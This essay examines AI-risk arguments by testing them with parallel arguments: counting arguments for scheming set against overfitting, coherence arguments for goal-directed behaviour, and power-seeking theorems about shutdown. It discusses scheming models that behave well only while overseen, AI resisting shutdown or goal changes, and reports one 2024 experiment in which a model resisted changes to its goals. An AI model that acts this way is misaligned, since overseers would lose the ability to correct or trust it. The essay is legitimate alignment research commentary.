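Losing confidence in a template is different from coming to disbelieve its conclusion. Suppose that before hearing Byrnes's argument, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a corrigible system will lose its corrigibility. If she knew that the template was reliable, she would raise this to 80%. If she knew that it was unreliable, she would ignore the argument and stay at 50%. With confidence t in the template, her belief should be

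0.8 × t + 0.5 × (1 − t).

This comes to 68% before any test, 57% after one clean failure and 52% after two. However many tests the template fails, her belief never drops below 50%, its level before she heard the argument. If she had started at 20% or 90%, the failures would have moved her back toward that figure. Two people can therefore agree that an argument has failed and still disagree about its conclusion as much as they did before hearing it.

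Bowles gives an example of the mistake to avoid. If no philosophers were rich, we could be sure that the philosopher next door isn't rich. Some philosophers are rich, so this argument fails, but we can't infer from its failure that he probably is rich.

A critic may even use a parallel argument that contradicts the target's conclusion without believing either conclusion. In David Hume's dialogues on religion, Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a machine, so it probably had a designer. Philo answers, without endorsing the idea, that the world also resembles a plant, so it probably grew from a seed. If the two arguments are about equally strong, neither should convince anybody.

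Repeated failure to find a good argument for a conclusion is at most indirect evidence against it. If many capable people have spent years looking and their best argument proves too much, there may not be a good one. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard they looked and whether they would have recognized a good argument, and we can learn little about either from one failed substitution.

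### Accepting the surprising conclusion

A defender can also keep the target argument and accept the parallel argument's conclusion. The philosopher Harry Gensler argued roughly that if you think abortion is normally permissible, consistency requires you to consent to having been aborted yourself, and you don't. Bryan Wilson replied that you don't consent to someone having prevented your conception either, so the same reasoning would show that contraception is normally wrong. Most people reject that conclusion, but some religious opponents of contraception already accept it, so Wilson's reply gives them no reason to reject Gensler's argument.

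When a rule conflicts with a particular inference, it is legitimate to revise either one. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Goodman described how people adjust the two to fit each other, changing a rule that leads to an inference they can't accept and rejecting an inference that breaks a rule they won't give up. The choice depends on which we are surer of, so the substitution test works only if we are surer that the parallel conclusion is false than that the template is good.

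Suppose, in the numerical example, that after thinking the parallel argument over we are only 80% sure its conclusion is false. Confidence in the template falls to 0.23, as before, if the conclusion is false, but rises to 0.73 if it is true, because the template has then passed a test. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.73, or about 0.33.

It helps if the defender can explain why the conclusion looked false. Goodman did this for a puzzle about ravens. A sheet of white paper is neither black nor a raven, so it seems to support the claim that all non-black things are non-ravens. That claim is logically equivalent to the claim that all ravens are black, so the paper seems to support this too, and we could apparently study ravens without leaving the house. Goodman accepted that the paper supports the claim if it is our only evidence. The result seems absurd because we can't help using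 other things we know. If we had no other evidence, the paper would equally support the claim that *no* ravens are black, so we would learn little about ravens this way.

Byrnes could easily accept that risky systems might not stay risky, since nobody knew whether they would. Accepting the same about capable systems would be much harder, because he would have to predict that further training will probably ruin a good model. Developers test that prediction every time they train one.

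## The counting argument for scheming, tested against overfitting

Shah tested Byrnes's argument with capability, which training rewards directly. In 2024 two machine learning researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, used overfitting to test an argument about scheming. Overfitting means fitting the training examples while failing on new ones. Scheming means behaving well in training in order to keep and later pursue goals the developers did not intend. For example, a model that cared only about paperclips might answer every question helpfully because it expected engineers to change its goal if it didn't.

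### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

A counting argument goes from "more of the possible systems have this property" to "training will probably produce it". Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out one about scheming, which he calls the strict counting argument:

1. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still do well.
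3. So among the possible models that do well in training, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming has to care about gold coins, about something that nearly always comes with them, or about the reward itself. A schemer could care about the long-run supply of paperclips or staples, because either goal gives it the same reason to collect coins for now. Line 2 assumes that scheming is a good way to pursue such goals. Carlsmith isn't sure it is, because training might keep changing a schemer's goals however well the model behaves.

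He doesn't endorse the strict version because he doubts the step from line 3 to line 4. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and he picks a restaurant at random, he will probably eat Chinese food. But if he chooses the cuisine first and loves Mexican food, the number of restaurants of each kind hardly matters. Gradient descent might likewise favour one class of models.

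Carlsmith also points out that almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet people build cars. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of training can halve the goals that remain. Then 100 steps would be enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. The figure of 2^100 is invented, and the calculation works only if training selects against scheming itself. Selecting for good performance isn't enough, because schemers perform well too.

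The version that does persuade him is the hazy counting argument:

1. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming and still do well in training, if scheming is a good strategy.
2. So unless we have some further reason to think training won't select a schemer, we should take the possibility seriously.

The number of goals still matters a little. Carlsmith wouldn't give the same weight to the idea that a model does well in training because it wants its developers to get raises, since that is only one goal among many. He admits the hazy argument is unprincipled, and says he may find it persuasive partly because the people around him take scheming seriously. Considering everything in his report, he put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than people, understands its situation, and was trained with standard methods.

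### Replacing "schemes" with "overfits"

Belrose and Pope published their parallel argument in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. It matches the strict version line by line:

| Line | Target argument | Parallel argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal. | A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function. |
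| 2 | A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. | A network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. |
| 3 | So there are more schemers. | So there are more networks that overfit. |
| 4 | So training will probably produce a schemer. | So training will probably produce a network that overfits. |

A function here is a complete list of which output goes with which input. Overfitting is a good substitute by the earlier criteria. Everyone in the dispute knows from using modern networks that they usually generalize. People also used to believe the parallel conclusion. A popular textbook from 2006 warned that infinitely many curves pass exactly through any set of data points, and that almost all of them are terrible at predicting the next point.

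Belrose and Pope work through the case of a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 possible pairs, and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one of these sums to every pair, so there are

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

functions in all. The training set had 992 problems. Fixing those answers leaves the other 99,999,008 free, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly is

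19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 10^430,096,561.

Only one of these functions is addition. A function picked at random from the rest would get about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million problems right, or 0.005%. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the share of functions that get more than half of them right, but it was too small for their software. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000. If training picked functions at random, no network would learn to add, but networks do learn addition from a training set of this size.

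The parallel argument's second false prediction is that larger networks generalize worse, because they can compute more functions and most of the extra ones are bad. In practice, wider networks usually generalize better.

Real networks can compute the bad functions, so we can't leave them out of the count as impossible. As evidence, Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss function that rewarded a network for failing on examples outside the training set. These "poisoned" networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of new examples right, on a task where guessing gets 50%. An ordinary network got 98.5%. The poisoned networks often had weights similar to the ordinary network's, so ordinary training passes near bad solutions without ending up at one.

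### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope think the mistake is inferring "likely" from "more". That inference relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. The principle works for dice only because manufacturers make each face equally likely to land up. Even then, the result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If every orientation of a falling die were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on their corners. And if we counted only two outcomes, "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event would have a 50% chance.

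*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, makes the same point with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle with its corners on the edge, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? It is longer if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre.

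- If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the third of the circle between the other two corners.
- If we pick the midpoint's distance from the centre at random, the answer is 1/2, because half of the possible distances are short enough.
- If we pick the midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4, because the inner disc has half the radius and so a quarter of the area.

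Each method treats something different as equally likely, and the question doesn't specify which method to use. Picking a goal at random has the same problem. The share of goals that lead to scheming depends on how we list the goals, and the counting argument gives no reason to think that any particular list reflects how training selects them.

Carlsmith replied that people can't give up this kind of reasoning altogether. If all we know is that one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer, it seems sensible to put the chance that it is Mortimer Snodgrass at about 1 in 1,000, even though nobody designed the town to be fair, as manufacturers design dice. Anyone who rejects indifference for AI goals should therefore explain why it works for the murderer. One answer is that the town comes with an obvious list of suspects, and there is no such list of possible AI goals.

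A commenter on the 2026 post objected that the choice of list hardly matters, because friendly goals would be rare on almost any list. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and substituted legs for friendly goals. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Most would produce something like a blob of brain. By the same reasoning, we should expect intelligent animals not to have legs. Nobody has counted these sequences, but the premise is plausible. The conclusion is plainly false, because legs are useful and evolution selected for them. Segyges notes that creationists similarly argue that evolution could not have found a working protein because so few arrangements of amino acids make one.

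The legs and overfitting tests are fairly independent, since natural selection explains the legs and something about neural networks explains the generalization. Together they are enough to reject the strict argument when it rests only on the number of options. The post still treats counting as some evidence, but as weaker evidence the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems.

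### Whether an AI has a slot for its goal

The parallel argument changes more than one word. The target argument counts goals, while the parallel argument counts answers to new examples. A defender of the target argument could say this difference matters, and Belrose and Pope tried to rebut that reply in advance.

The reply would draw on the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply indifference only to the variable that explains the others. If a machine cuts square tiles to a random width, the width determines the area, so we may treat all widths as equally likely but not all areas. If an AI had a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursued whatever goal was in the slot, the goal would explain the behaviour, so on Huemer's view we could be indifferent between goals but not between behaviours. The counting argument for scheming might then survive while the one for overfitting failed.

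Belrose and Pope reject this picture of AI, which they call goal realism. They think a network learns many habits suited to different situations, and that its "goal" is just our summary of them. They add that a real goal slot would be wasteful, because the engine would have to be ready to pursue any goal, and training does better by specializing.

They also argue that a system with an explicit internal target might not pursue it in the way people fear. Their example is a hospital planner that uses a language model to suggest surgical plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. Even with a huge number of suggestions, they expect the planner to pick a plan that exploits errors in the scoring, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever, rather than one that blackmails the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

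Belrose and Pope's other example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all the dots are flies, a frog with either aim catches the same food, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, that there is no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. Belrose and Pope think training has the same task, which is easier than producing a precise aim.

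The frog seems a better example for the other side. In front of a screen of moving dots, it will snap at them and go hungry, whether or not there was ever a fact about what it was aiming at. The worry about scheming also concerns what a system does when its situation changes. We can describe a schemer without mentioning a goal slot, as a system that behaves well while its developers can correct it and badly once they can't. Carlsmith also argued against the reductionist view by pointing out that wanting to go to New York is an ordinary explanation of why he buys a ticket there. An AI that planned as people do would have goals in that sense, even if they were spread messily across the network.

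Belrose later explained that the discussion of goals was only a backup argument, which someone who already rejects the principle of indifference doesn't need. The section still shows that a defender of the strict argument can't use Huemer's principle without giving some evidence that trained networks have something like a goal slot.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and one of Carlsmith's sources for the counting argument, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training sets a model's weights, and many different settings of the weights compute the same function. In his view, we should count those settings, or the programs they implement, instead of functions.

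He illustrated this with data points that lie on a straight line. Many programs draw the same line, and any part of a program that does nothing can contain anything. There are therefore many ways to learn the line, even though it may look as if there is only one, and a vast number of ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

To extend another commenter's example, suppose a network can hold one megabyte, or 8 million bits. If memorizing the training data takes half of that, the other 4 million bits are free, and there are 2^4,000,000 networks that memorize. If the simple rule takes only 8,000 bits, 7,992,000 bits are free, and there are 2^7,992,000 networks that follow the rule. Networks that follow the rule therefore outnumber those that memorize by a factor of 2^3,992,000.

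Counted this way, line 3 of the parallel argument is false because most of the networks that fit the data also generalize. On Mizrahi's false-premise reading, the parallel argument refutes the target argument only if the target's line 3 is also false. So the substitution doesn't refute a counting argument about programs, but anyone who makes such an argument now has to show that more programs scheme than don't.

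Byrnes, who also doubted that corrigibility would last, suggested that a program can be simpler if it leaves its goal unspecified, since "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness". Whatever random bits come next will then serve as the goal, and nearly any goal gives a clever enough AI a reason to behave well in training. Simple programs leave more bits free, so counting programs is equivalent to preferring simple ones. Byrnes granted that deception takes complicated planning, but said that the argument already assumes a powerful AI that can plan.

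Carlsmith thinks any such advantage is small. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most 0.0001% of the model, so a simpler goal saves a schemer no more than that. But a schemer also has to work out that it should behave well for now. If that takes ten of the 10,000 steps a model can do in sequence, it uses 0.1% of those steps, a thousand times the percentage saved in weights. Saving weights isn't really comparable to saving time, and Byrnes thought the extra time might be negligible. Still, the calculation shows that a simpler goal isn't enough to make scheming simpler overall.

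Alex Turner, who had answered Byrnes's million conditions with the mock proof about valleys, wrote a memo on the dispute in March 2024. The memo grew out of a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, which Turner preferred to the published version because it traced the mistake to counting functions rather than to the principle of indifference. Turner concluded that the well-known counting arguments give almost no evidence that ordinary training will produce schemers, and admitted writing two papers based on irrelevant counting arguments. The memo excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, so it leaves out much of what companies now build.

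Hubinger agreed that nobody should count functions, but said he never had. Turner didn't believe him, because in an earlier talk Hubinger had said there was essentially only one model whose goals exactly match people's. If he had been counting settings of the weights, he would have found an enormous number, since a network's neurons can swap places without changing what the network does. Hubinger replied that he had been simplifying for a talk. When an audience member asked him at the time, he said that by "model space" he usually meant either weights or functions, so the record partly supports both of them.

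Hubinger also wrote that he didn't think anyone understood the space of weights well enough to count in it effectively, which matters more than what he meant in the talk. His version of the argument survives the overfitting test, but its main premise, that more settings of the weights lead to scheming, has not been established. Belrose called that premise "a substantive empirical claim" that could easily be false.

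### Measuring the space of weights

Researchers have started to measure how much of weight space different kinds of network occupy, but so far they have only compared networks that generalize with networks that don't. According to the volume hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the training data, the ones that generalize take up far more space. If so, it shouldn't matter much whether we find a network by gradient descent or by guessing weights.

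Chiang and colleagues tested this literally, drawing weights at random until a network fit the training data. On small tasks, these networks generalized about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein later got worse results from guessing, and attributed the earlier success to details of the set-up. They could use no more than 32 training examples, because guessing becomes too slow with more. Yang and colleagues used a different method with much more data, and often found that typical networks did as well as trained ones or better.

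Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used small networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so the simplest one, with 75,958 weights, has 2^75,958 possible settings. To estimate how many of these reach each level of accuracy, a computer flips a few weights at a time and becomes less and less willing to return to levels it has already visited often. How unwilling it has to become shows how common each level is. For handwritten digits, the simplest network gave these accuracies on new images:

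| Training images | Typical network that fits them all | Network trained by gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Guessing a digit is right 10% of the time, and a function picked at random from all those that fit the training images would do no better on new images. The typical network, which was not trained, does much better even with 30 images. This supports Hubinger's reply. Counting functions predicts overfitting, while counting weight settings predicts a good deal of generalization. But gradient descent does better still, so even a correct count wouldn't fully predict what training produces. This gap shrank with more data in most but not all comparisons.

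The theory is also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves that, for a simplified kind of network, guessing generalizes worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025) also make such measurements in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They move a trained network's weights in random directions until its behaviour noticeably changes, then use the distances to estimate what share of possible weight settings would behave like it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated chance of drawing such weights at random is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Training still produced that model, so we can't infer much from the rarity of a kind of network without comparing it with the rarity of the alternatives.

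Researchers compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one and estimated that the poisoned network ended up occupying less volume in parameter space. This helps explain why training doesn't usually produce such networks, even though they exist nearby. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of its training, and the smaller volume only when it began to overfit. The researchers don't know how accurate their estimates are.

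Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, also found that poisoned networks occupy less room, even when the wrongly labelled examples were only about 3% of the training data. Less reassuringly, they found that a network trained on all 60,000 images in a standard set of handwritten digits also fits any 1% of them, and generalizes far better than a network trained on that 1% alone. Training on the 1% never finds that network, because in that setting it occupies much less room than the networks that training does find. So training tends towards the solution that takes up the most room, which need not be the best one available.

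If schemers take up more volume in parameter space than honest models, this tendency would make scheming more likely. Like a poisoned network, a schemer behaves well on the training data and differently elsewhere, and the extra machinery this requires should reduce its volume. But on Byrnes's account, a schemer takes up more volume because its goal can be almost anything. Scherlis and Belrose hope their method will eventually help detect scheming, but they haven't tested it on a schemer.

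### How much the hazy argument supports

Belrose and Pope say the hazy argument fails the same test. There seemed to be lots of ways for a network to overfit, so by the same reasoning people should have taken overfitting seriously, but it did not happen.

Carlsmith accepted the parallel but saw nothing wrong with it. He thought it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before the evidence came in. He returned to Bob, whose town now has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. We should think it quite likely that Bob ate Chinese food on Saturday. Carlsmith doesn't think we should change our minds much about the restaurant if we then learn that Bob went golfing the week before, even though the town has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses.

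The hazy counting argument's conclusion is only that we should take scheming seriously, and one surprise can't refute that. But gradient descent has surprised people more than once, on images, speech and language, by finding solutions that generalize when counting the options suggested it would overfit. We should therefore put less trust in counting as a guide to what gradient descent will find. How much less is hard to say, because all of these surprises concern generalization and may have a single cause.

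Another defence, from a commenter, is that networks avoid overfitting because researchers worked hard to stop it. The first attempts at training probably did overfit, and nobody has done the same work on scheming yet. This can't be the whole explanation, because the typical networks that Pakman and colleagues measured generalized fairly well without any training, although people had designed their architecture. The commenter's point is stronger as a warning about the future. Researchers can detect overfitting just by testing a network on examples it hasn't seen. A schemer would pass that test, because it behaves well whenever it thinks people are checking. So even if the two problems were equally likely to arise, scheming would be harder to notice and correct.

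Belrose and Pope think the same bias that prevents overfitting could also prevent scheming. They say that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith replies that a schemer is consistent in another sense, because it pursues the same goal throughout. He would gladly stop relying on counting if someone could show that training disfavours schemers, and he thinks that question is more useful to investigate than the philosophy of indifference.

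The hazy argument therefore still gives a reason to look for scheming, but it doesn't support a particular probability. Carlsmith's 25% depends on his judgements about whether scheming would help a model achieve its goals and what training would favour, and neither judgement follows from the number of possible goals.

Belrose and Pope's own estimate has a similar weakness. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of one argument for scheming is hardly evidence against scheming, so such a confident estimate needs its own support. They offer only brief remarks about what networks tend to learn, and leave the details for a later post. Their estimate also looks harder to defend since the 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its goals, although a model can do that without seeking power.

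## Testing the argument that capable AI will pursue goals

Carlsmith's 25% estimate was for a model that already has goals, and every argument about scheming assumes that AI will have some. Many writers have tried to derive this assumption from a theorem in economics. People can exploit an agent whose choices don't fit together, they reason, and a capable AI wouldn't let that happen. This is the coherence argument. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), traces it to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro and sets it out roughly like this before rejecting it:

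1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to follow a strategy that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI won't follow such strategies.
3. So we can represent a sufficiently advanced AI as maximizing expected utility.
4. So it will probably pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down.

### Axioms and money pumps

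Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A coin flip between outcomes with utilities of 10 and 2 has an expected utility of 6, so an agent that maximizes expected utility prefers it to a guaranteed outcome with a utility of 5. Economists call any such set of outcomes and probabilities a lottery.

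John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
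- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z, and likewise at any other odds.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The argument that an agent can be exploited if it breaks an axiom relies on money pumps, not on the theorem itself. A money pump is a series of trades that drains such an agent of money. Suppose a trading program prefers copper to zinc, zinc to tin, and tin to copper, and will pay $1 to swap a metal for one it prefers. It starts with a tonne of copper. A dealer gives it tin for the copper and $1, then zinc for the tin and $1, then copper for the zinc and $1. The program has its copper back but is $3 poorer, and after 1,000 rounds it has lost $3,000.

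### The robot that only twitches

In 2018, two years before his exchange with Byrnes, Shah tested the step from line 3 to line 4 by replacing the advanced AI with a robot that only twitches.

Suppose the robot makes three twitches, each to the left or the right, and its program is always left, right, left. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the three twitches, and define

U(a₁, a₂, a₃) = [a₁ = left] + [a₂ = right] + [a₃ = left],

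where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The robot scores 3, and each of the other seven possible histories scores 2 or less. So the robot maximizes U perfectly. The same recipe works for any system. We give it a point whenever it does what it was going to do anyway, given everything that has happened so far.

Line 3 is therefore true of the robot, but line 4 is false, because the robot has no use for resources and won't resist anyone who unplugs it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. On Mizrahi's invalid-form reading, the error is inferring "pursues goals" from "maximizes some utility function".

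The trading program can be defended in the same way, because its goal might have been exactly that sequence of swaps. An example from Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) makes this defence more plausible. Someone pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, but the airline hasn't exploited them if they wanted a holiday.

In a later substitution, Shah replaced our world with one where an AI can predict everything with certainty. Most of the axioms concern gambles, so they matter little in that world, and the only remaining requirement is that the AI's preferences be transitive. But an AI with perfect foresight would hardly be less dangerous, and it would be strange if transitive preferences alone made it a threat.

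Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, and he wasn't arguing that AI will be safe. He bases this expectation on facts about people and training rather than on the theorem.

### Limiting what the utility function can be about

The obvious fix is to let utility depend only on outcomes. Suppose the robot's twitch always leaves it 1 cm to the left of where it started, and its utility depends only on where it finishes. If we watch it once, we can still say it wanted to be in that exact spot.

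This excuse fails if we try the robot from many starting points. From each one, it could have finished 3 cm to the left, 1 cm to the left, 1 cm to the right or 3 cm to the right. If finishing 1 cm to the left is always the best option, then every spot must be at least as good as the spots 2 cm to either side of it. That is possible only if the robot's utility function rates all the spots it could reach as equally good, and nobody would call that indifference a goal. By contrast, a robot that headed for its charger from every starting point could have a utility function that rates spots nearer the charger as better.

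Shah accepts that expected utility is a meaningful idea when we know how a system would behave in other circumstances. But if utility is limited to the final state of the world, someone has to show that the AI cares about outcomes, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove. This limit also rules out some ordinary values, such as a chess player's desire to win without cheating, which depends on how the final position came about.

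Yudkowsky thinks training supplies the missing premise. If developers score an AI on later results, strategies that run in circles will score badly, and training will eliminate any preference for circular histories. A commenter called this a good argument but said it combines a reason to think the AI cares about outcomes with an account of what a very competent AI would do if it did. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had tended to assume the first part. Developers do now reward models for results that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests, so the premise is plausible, but it depends on how companies train AI and would be false of an AI they trained differently.

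Ronny Fernandez offers another way to repair the argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He suggests that a system's behaviour will seem goal-directed if it is *useful* to model the system as a utility maximizer. The short description "it is trying to win" predicts many of a chess engine's moves. The robot's utility function doesn't help us predict its behaviour, because we have to know every twitch before we can write the function down. This is a sensible account of the difference between the two, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that an advanced AI will be like the chess engine.

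### Pressure towards coherence

In her reply to Shah, Grace makes a weaker claim than Yudkowsky does, and it is harder to refute. She grants that any behaviour could be coherent, but points out that a particular system may be incoherent given the preferences it actually has. Her example is an assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could invent a utility function that makes these choices sensible. But if the assistant really prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to change, and the people who built it have a reason to change it.

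She expects such changes to make a system more goal-directed on average, because inconsistency wastes effort. For example, a company that goes through three chief executives with different plans will spend much of its time undoing its own work. Few systems would resolve a conflict between their preferences by coming to want an elaborate sequence of twitches.

The twitching robot doesn't refute this claim, because it has no preferences to make consistent. People are a better substitute, because they have preferences and often try to reconcile them. But, as Grace notes, people still aren't coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. So the pressure toward coherence may be real, but we can't infer that it will turn a system into a utility maximizer within any particular time.

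The pressure to fix inconsistencies may not make a creature more coherent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a creature that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its preference between oranges and pears is inconsistent with the others, and decides to value the two equally. It still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, but now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, so it is as incoherent as before. Grace guesses that such repairs are less common than successful ones, but doesn't know.

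She also describes systems that reliably bring something about without maximizing anything. A household robot might tidy up by following a huge number of rules, such as raising its hands when it is in the kitchen and they are by its legs. It would keep the house tidy without looking for strange new ways to tidy, and unless some rule led it to modify itself, nothing would push it to become more coherent. A thermostat that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees is at the far end of her spectrum. Customers have good reason to avoid that thermostat, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

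### Incoherence that costs nothing

Thornley objects to line 1. He argues that none of the theorems people cite for it shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or else follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Some, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't concern such strategies. Others concern only an agent's beliefs, or assume from the start that its preferences are complete. Some readers disagreed with him about terminology, complaining that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a coherence theorem in any ordinary sense. It matters more whether a money pump can force an agent to have complete preferences.

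Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were exactly indifferent, adding $1 to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still can't choose with the dollar added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

This could let someone exploit her. Suppose she owns the egg and $1. She swaps them for the album, since she doesn't prefer either option, and then swaps the album for the egg alone for the same reason. She has now lost $1. She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg with $1, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This policy never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades. It protects her from every money pump of this kind, even though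 we still can't represent her preferences with a utility function.

This is consistent with Shah's result that everything maximizes some utility function, because Shah and Thornley assign utilities to different things. Shah's function scores whole histories of actions, and we could write one for the woman in Thornley's example too. Thornley shows that no set of numbers for the egg, the album and the dollar matches her preferences. An argument that relies on the theorem has to use one kind of function throughout. It can't rely on a function over histories, which always exists but implies nothing about goals, and then draw the stronger conclusions that need a function over goods, which doesn't always exist.

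Researchers have tried to use such gaps. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) describes agents that have preferences between runs of the same length but not between shorter and longer runs. The researchers hope that such an agent would do its job well without giving anything up to prevent or hasten its own shutdown.

The philosopher Adam Bales also examined the argument from exploitation, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), and concluded that it fails. Line 2 has a separate problem, since avoiding every possible loss may not be worth the effort. If an inconsistency costs an AI $3 a year and finding it would cost $50 in computing, a sensible AI might leave it alone for a decade.

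### What most reward functions favour

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues assumed that an AI follows an optimal policy, meaning the best possible way of earning some reward, and asked what such policies have in common. They didn't try to show that an AI will have goals.

In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of three places. The four endings are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in some order, and there are 24 ways to assign the points. Shutdown is worth the most in only six of them, so in the other 18 the best policy is to stay on. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, for most ways of rearranging the rewards, optimal policies keep options open. They conjectured that such policies also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

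The mathematics is sound, but this is another counting argument, and developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) makes this point by substituting moral value for reward. Someone meeting an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffle the moral values of these four acts, helping is best in only a quarter of the arrangements, but we don't conclude that a decent person will probably harm her.

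Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and that it can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, the best state has a 75% chance of being in Dreamland. The chance that shutdown is best has risen from 25% to 75%, though only the description has changed. If a sophisticated AI didn't treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, developers could get rid of a dangerous AI by offering it Dreamland. It is more believable that the AI would treat them as much the same, and then the number of states is a poor guide to whether it will resist shutdown. As with Bertrand's chords, the result depends on how we list the possibilities.

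A trained network may also differ from an optimal policy. Training might never find the optimal policy, and a network that earns a high reward may not have reward as its goal. In a follow-up paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, and that most of these goals would lead it to seek power. The theorems don't establish this conjecture about training. This paper and the 2021 one are presumably the two of his own that Turner criticized in his 2024 memo.

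Even an AI that resists shutdown need not try to take over. Thorstad points out that he would like more money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He doesn't show that an AI will have similar scruples, only that people who warn of a takeover have to argue that it won't.

### Goals picked at random

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants the assumption that Thorstad attacks. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires we pick at random, and asks what she will probably do. The usual answer is that she will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Gallow replies that if "power" means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, this is true but trivial. Free birthday candles are also worth having, since they might come in handy, but nobody expects a superintelligent AI to build robots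 that wield them.

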